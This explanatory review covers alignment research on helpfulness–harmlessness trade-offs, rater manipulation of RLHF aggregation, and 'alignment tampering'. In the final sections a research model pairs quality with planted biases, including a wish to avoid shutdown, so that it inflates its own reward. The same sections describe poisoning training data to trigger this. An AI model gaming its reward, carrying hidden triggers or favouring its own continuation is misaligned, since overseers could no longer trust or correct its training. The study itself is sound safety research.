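Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start from DPO losses for each aim and call their method RACO. An ordinary weighted loss would follow $g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$, where the weights reflect how much the developer cares about each aim. RACO builds on an older method, CAGrad, that looks near $g_0$ for the step with the best worst-case improvement:

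$$\max_{d}\; \min\big(g_1^\top d,\; g_2^\top d\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The constant $c$ limits how far the step $d$ can depart from the weighted sum. Chen and colleagues found that this correction could favour the less important aim too much, so they capped each aim's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave that aim. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the cap would reduce a share of 0.6 for the second aim to 0.2.

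Chen and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models with 4 billion parameters on separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and report that RACO achieved better trade-offs than two rival methods. Some of the gains on one goal came with losses on the other. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's models were much more helpful than the rivals' but slightly less harmless. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, chose RACO's responses in 43% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the model, the weights and the rival method. Chen and colleagues also prove that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero too. RACO may follow a better path during training, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a compromise that a weighted sum could never reach.

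The stronger claim comes from Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, who trained Qwen3-4B with one model scoring usefulness and another scoring harm. Their starting point is that two gradients can agree in direction and still combine badly, because the longer one dominates the sum. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the gradients' lengths and $u_1$ and $u_2$ their directions, the plain sum is $n_1u_1 + n_2u_2$. ORPG moves the update part of the way towards a more balanced direction, such as

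$$v = \sqrt{n_1}\,u_1 + \sqrt{n_2}\,u_2$$

A gradient nine times as long as the other then counts three times as much in $v$. The closer the two gradients are in direction, the further ORPG moves towards $v$, and it keeps the step's overall length unchanged. When the gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other.

The scores below are averages over three sets of prompts. GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them together, is an outside comparison.

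| | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| ORPG without conflict correction | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Nearly all of ORPG's advantage over the plain sum comes from balancing gradients that did not conflict. The two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction for most of training. Fang and colleagues recorded no conflicts with the plain sum. With the full method, some appeared late in training, and the method corrected 6.5% of its updates on average. CAGrad, which prioritizes whichever aim is doing worst, did slightly worse than the plain sum.

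When the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness agree, a small training step can improve both, but later steps may not. A model that is still mediocre at both has room to improve on both, and conflicts may begin only after the easy improvements have been made, which would fit their late appearance here. Each gradient is also an average over many prompts. Fang and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, most of which have a good answer that is also harmless. A few prompts that force a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness would barely affect the average.

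The results on separate prompt sets support this caution. On Alpaca, ORPG's harmlessness score was 0.76 points higher than that of the best outside method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set built around safety, the lead was only 0.03. Ordinary GRPO raised the untrained model's harmlessness score on that set from 6.40 to 6.94, and ORPG raised it to 6.97. The evaluation scores appear to come from the same usefulness and harm models that supplied the training rewards. If so, some of the improvement may reflect biases in how those models score responses.

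### What explains the disagreement

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| | Model size | Signal for both aims | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanwar and Atanasova | up to 1.7B | Pooled labels | Single-aim reward models | Usually worse than the better one |
| Plaut | 7–14B | Average of two scores | Starting model and single-aim training | Same trade-off |
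| Chen and colleagues | 4B | Two separate losses | Other joint methods | Better trade-off |
| Fang and colleagues | 4B | Two separate rewards | Other joint methods | Higher on both |

A method can outperform its rivals on both helpfulness and harmlessness and still face a trade-off between them. For example, changing the weights in RACO makes its models more helpful but less harmless. Chen et al. and Fang et al. show that earlier joint methods could be improved, which is compatible with Plaut's findings.

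Model size probably matters for the reward models, since mixing hurt the larger SmolLM2 models less. Size can't explain the other results, because Plaut's models were the largest of the four groups and still showed a trade-off, while the reported gains came from models of 4 billion parameters.

The judge's definition of helpfulness accounts for some of the conflict in Plaut's results. ToolEmu's original helpfulness score overlapped heavily with safety, so Plaut removed every mention of safety from the judge's instructions to measure the two separately. Under the new instructions, the judge gave a model full marks for helpfulness when it guessed a metformin dose, but 2 out of 3 when the same model, after safety training, asked what the new dose should be. Few doctors would call the second response less helpful. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead counts a well-explained refusal as partly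 helpful, which makes helpfulness and harmlessness look more compatible.

Whether the two aims conflict also depends on the task. An agent unsure about a dose can look it up or ask, and the apparent conflict goes away. A chatbot asked how to set off a firework charge from a distance can ask who the user is, but it can't check the answer. Here the conflict comes from uncertainty about the user, and no way of combining gradients can supply the missing information. When the user plainly wants to hurt someone, the aims conflict even with full information about the user.

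Training method is the explanation with the least direct evidence, because no study compared two of these methods on the same tasks with the same judge. RACO and Plaut's joint training both used DPO on existing responses, so DPO alone can't fully explain why their results differ. With little extra work, someone could rebuild Plaut's joint dataset to include pairs in which a careful success beats a refusal and others in which it beats a reckless success, then train the same four models again. If the results still fell on the same line as before, that would be much stronger evidence of a conflict inside the models.

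## Whether raters or the model itself can manipulate the merged score

Raters who know that a model will learn from their answers may have a reason to lie, though most research on merged preferences assumes that they answer honestly. The model can also distort the comparisons even if no rater lies, because it usually writes the responses that raters compare.

### How a false answer can pay

Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for last, A wins the Borda count by 8 points to 7. B wins by 7 to 6 if the two raters falsely report B, C, A. By moving C, which all five raters like least, above A, they take two points from A and leave B's total unchanged.

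Raters in RLHF compare pairs instead of ranking all the options, but they can tell the same lie in a single comparison. The two raters falsely choose C over A and answer honestly when they compare B with A or C.

| | Honest answers | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choosing A over B | 60% | 60% |
| Raters choosing A over C | 100% | 60% |
| Raters choosing B over C | 100% | 100% |
| A's average win rate | 0.70 | 0.57 |
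| B's average win rate | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A Bradley–Terry fit to the honest answers scores A about 0.41 points above B. After the lie, the new fit scores B about 0.30 points above A, even though three of the five raters still choose A over B.

The lie can also fail. If only one of the two raters lies, A and B tie. If the other three respond by ranking C above B, A wins again with 6 points, but C comes close with 5.

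Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a different voting rule would not remove the problem. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings, when voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Under those conditions, a voter can sometimes gain by lying unless the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. With only two options, a majority vote is safe because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

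The theorem implies that some lie benefits the liar on some set of ballots, so a rule can resist one lie and still be vulnerable to another. The Nash method would still choose A in the five-rater example, because A beats each rival by three votes to two even after the lie. On Conitzer and colleagues' 23 ballots, however, two voters who rank the options C, B, A can gain by overstating their support for A, the option they like least. If they falsely place A above B, C's share of the answers rises from 9% to 33% and A's falls from 27% to 20%.

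### How much one rater can change

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the trained policy. Each rater's true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, but the rater can answer as if the weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by answering dishonestly, whatever the other raters do.

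They prove that two existing methods fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each rater's reward cautiously and maximises the total, while MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. In the example for Pessimistic Social Welfare, one rater values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Response $a$ offers 0.5 of each feature, and $b$ offers 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both raters answer honestly, $a$ wins with a total reward of 1, against 0.75 for $b$. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, $a$ appears worthless to that rater and its total falls to 0.5. Response $b$ then wins, which raises the first rater's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because a rater who pretends to get nothing from a response appears to be the worst off.

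In the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would have delivered. To illustrate the proof with made-up numbers, suppose nine raters each gain about 1 from $a$ and nothing from $b$, while a tenth gains nothing from $a$ and 0.01 from $b$. The tenth rater claims to care enormously about a feature that only $b$ has and that nobody values. If the method allows claims as large as 9, the tenth rater can slightly outweigh the nine honest raters combined. The method then chooses $b$, and total welfare falls from about 9 to 0.01.

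Raters can exaggerate in this way by answering more consistently than they would if they followed their true preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who always chooses $b$ appears to prefer it by many points, even if the true preference is slight. The damage is so large because the method estimates each rater's reward separately and then sums the estimates. Pooling all the comparisons limits a rater's influence on any win rate to that rater's share of the answers.

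*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more reassuring result for raters who can misreport which response they prefer but not how strongly. In that case, RLHF converges to voting by issues, a strategyproof rule that decides each issue separately. This result suits cases where the issues are independent of one another. It can't hold for every set of responses, because the two liars in the five-rater example succeed just by reversing a choice.

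Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method would have to act as a dictatorship or choose between two fixed responses. With ten raters, a dictator's favourite response may be worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the other nine, while another response is worth nearly 1 to all ten. Choosing the dictator's favourite then achieves only about a tenth of the best welfare.

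### Using the median rater

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding assumptions. Their method estimates each rater's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data.

Taking the median of the raters' weights makes exaggeration useless. If five raters give a feature weights of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2, the average is −0.6 and the median is −1. If the last rater claims a weight of 20, the average rises to 3, but the median is still −1.

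The method is only approximately strategyproof, because noise in the estimates can still give raters a small reason to lie. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the bound on what a rater can gain is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The loss in average welfare, compared with the best policy, is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

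leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average. The second is the cost of limited data, and it grows with the number of raters. To keep the second term constant while doubling the raters, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

These guarantees require that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. If the features are helpfulness and harmlessness, some policy must be able to maximize both, so the assumption excludes any inherent conflict between them.

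The welfare guarantee also needs the median to approach the average as the number of raters grows. According to the proof, this holds for any distribution without heavy tails, but it isn't true when opinions are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has an average value of 3.2 but a median of −1, however many raters there are. Using the median stops people from pretending to care intensely, but it also ignores the students who really do. The paper is entirely theoretical, so how the method would perform on a language model is unknown.

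### Charging raters for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging raters to try to make honest reporting in their interest. Raters divide 100% between the possible answers instead of choosing one. The combining rule takes the lowest percentage anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the paper's example, one rater favors a split of 60% and 40% between two answers, while everyone else favors 20% and 80%. Honest reports produce 33% and 67%. If the first rater instead reports about 87% and 13%, the result becomes 60% and 40%, the split that rater wanted, no matter how many others take part.

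To prevent this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The combining rule picks the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Each rater then pays a charge equal to the extra distance that their report imposes on the others:

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, \text{result}) - \min_p \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

Here $P_j$ is another rater's report and $d$ measures the distance between two opinions. The second term is the smallest total distance the other raters could have had without rater $i$.

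A simplified version with squared distances shows why raters don't gain by lying. Two raters give the first answer 0.2 and a third gives it 0.8, so the result is the average, 0.4. The third rater's squared distance from the result is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and the rater also pays a charge of 0.08, for a total loss of 0.24. Claiming 1.0 would raise the result to 0.47 and reduce the squared distance to 0.11, so the rater would gain from the lie if there were no charge. But the charge would rise to 0.14, bringing the total loss to 0.25.

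The charge avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because raters now care about money as well as the result. Unlike the median, it accounts for how strongly people hold their opinions. However, it assumes that $d$ correctly measures, in the same units as the payment, how much each rater minds an unwelcome result. A campaigner who would give up a day's pay to change a chatbot's politics doesn't fit that assumption. The theorem also covers only one rater lying alone, not a group that coordinates its answers.

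Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that a large developer could build it into raters' pay. They tested personalised reward models and ways of combining rewards in their experiments, but not the charge. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, so they looked for a method without them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists older payment schemes for questions with no answer key. One is output agreement, which pays people when their answers match someone else's. It could encourage careless raters to pay attention, but it would also push raters with unusual opinions to give the popular answer instead of their own.

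### A model that pairs a bias with quality

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a problem that can arise even when raters are honest. A comparison records which response someone preferred, but not why. If a model's better responses also contain some bias, raters will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favour the bias too. Because the model writes the responses being compared, it can influence its own reward, even without knowing that it is in training.

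The researchers created such a model from Qwen2.5-7B. It learned to respond to prompts containing "can you" in two ways, about equally often. Some responses were helpful and safe but kept mentioning AI, and the others were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a training pair.

In 41.2% of the pairs, only the winning response contained the word "AI", and in 0.12% only the losing response did. For twenty human raters, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. When two responses had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word in 79.4% of pairs, so it was not choosing responses because of the word. But the reward model learned to favor the word, and preferred the response containing it in 76.9% of such pairs.

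Training on these preferences with either PPO or DPO raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. The trained model also beat the original more often, so a developer watching only its win rate would have seen steady improvement.

Best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, raised the share from 20% to 60% with 16 samples. It also amplified nine other biases the researchers had planted in the same way, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a wish to avoid shutdown. The share rose from 11% to 33% when biased responses were only slightly better than the rest, but didn't rise when they were about equally good.

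Much of the best-of-N result can occur without a faulty reward model. In a version without the trigger phrase, 45.4% of single responses were biased. If every biased response were better than every unbiased one, a perfect judge would choose a biased response 70% of the time from two samples and 91% from four. The actual figures were 65% and 82%. Four outside reward models that penalized the word "AI" also amplified the bias, because the good responses contained it.

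Hahm and colleagues used the comparisons to train two smaller models that lacked the planted pattern, which is a better test of whether the comparisons themselves pass on the bias. The share of biased responses rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The effect is real but much weaker than the rise to 100%.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is meant to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing response comes from a different prompt. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models. The table gives the highest levels reached in PPO training.

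| | Biased responses | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |

The responses improved less when the bias grew less. Collecting new comparisons from the trained model and starting again had a similar result. By the fifth round, the bias grew much more slowly because both responses in most pairs contained it, so the comparisons no longer favoured it. But quality also improved more slowly.

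The researchers also tried to detect tampering by checking whether a model's responses to a prompt fell into two distinct groups, one with higher rewards. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. However, only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the trigger, and the test missed 44% of the prompts that contained it. It is therefore better at warning that something may be wrong than at identifying the affected prompts.

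The experiment with equally good responses suggests a more direct remedy. Developers could add strong, unbiased responses from other models or human writers to the comparisons, so that quality no longer predicts the bias. To do this deliberately, they would need to know which bias to look for.

### From theory to deployed systems

The theorems show that raters can sometimes gain by lying, but a real rater would find it harder to work out which lie would help. In the five-rater example, the two liars know all the responses and how everyone else will vote. A crowdworker usually sees two responses to one prompt and doesn't know how others will vote. A single worker can still affect the result, though. About 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic's early data, each contributing about 4% of the total on average. If one of them had supplied 4% of the answers on some pair of responses, reversing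 those answers would have moved the win rate by four percentage points, enough to change a close result.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that users and red-teamers may also want to steer a model. Deployed products do learn from users. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, used their thumbs-up ratings. That case isn't evidence of strategic rating, because users who honestly enjoyed flattery would have produced the same signal.

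The evidence for alignment tampering comes from models that researchers trained to behave this way. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether it arises in ordinary training, but cite earlier findings that make it plausible. In one, reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed political bias. An attacker could also induce tampering by planting examples in a model's training data. The experiments suggest that a few examples might be enough. When only 5% of the comparisons favoured a biased response and the rest came from HH-RLHF, best-of-N sampling amplified the bias about as much as with the original tampered data.
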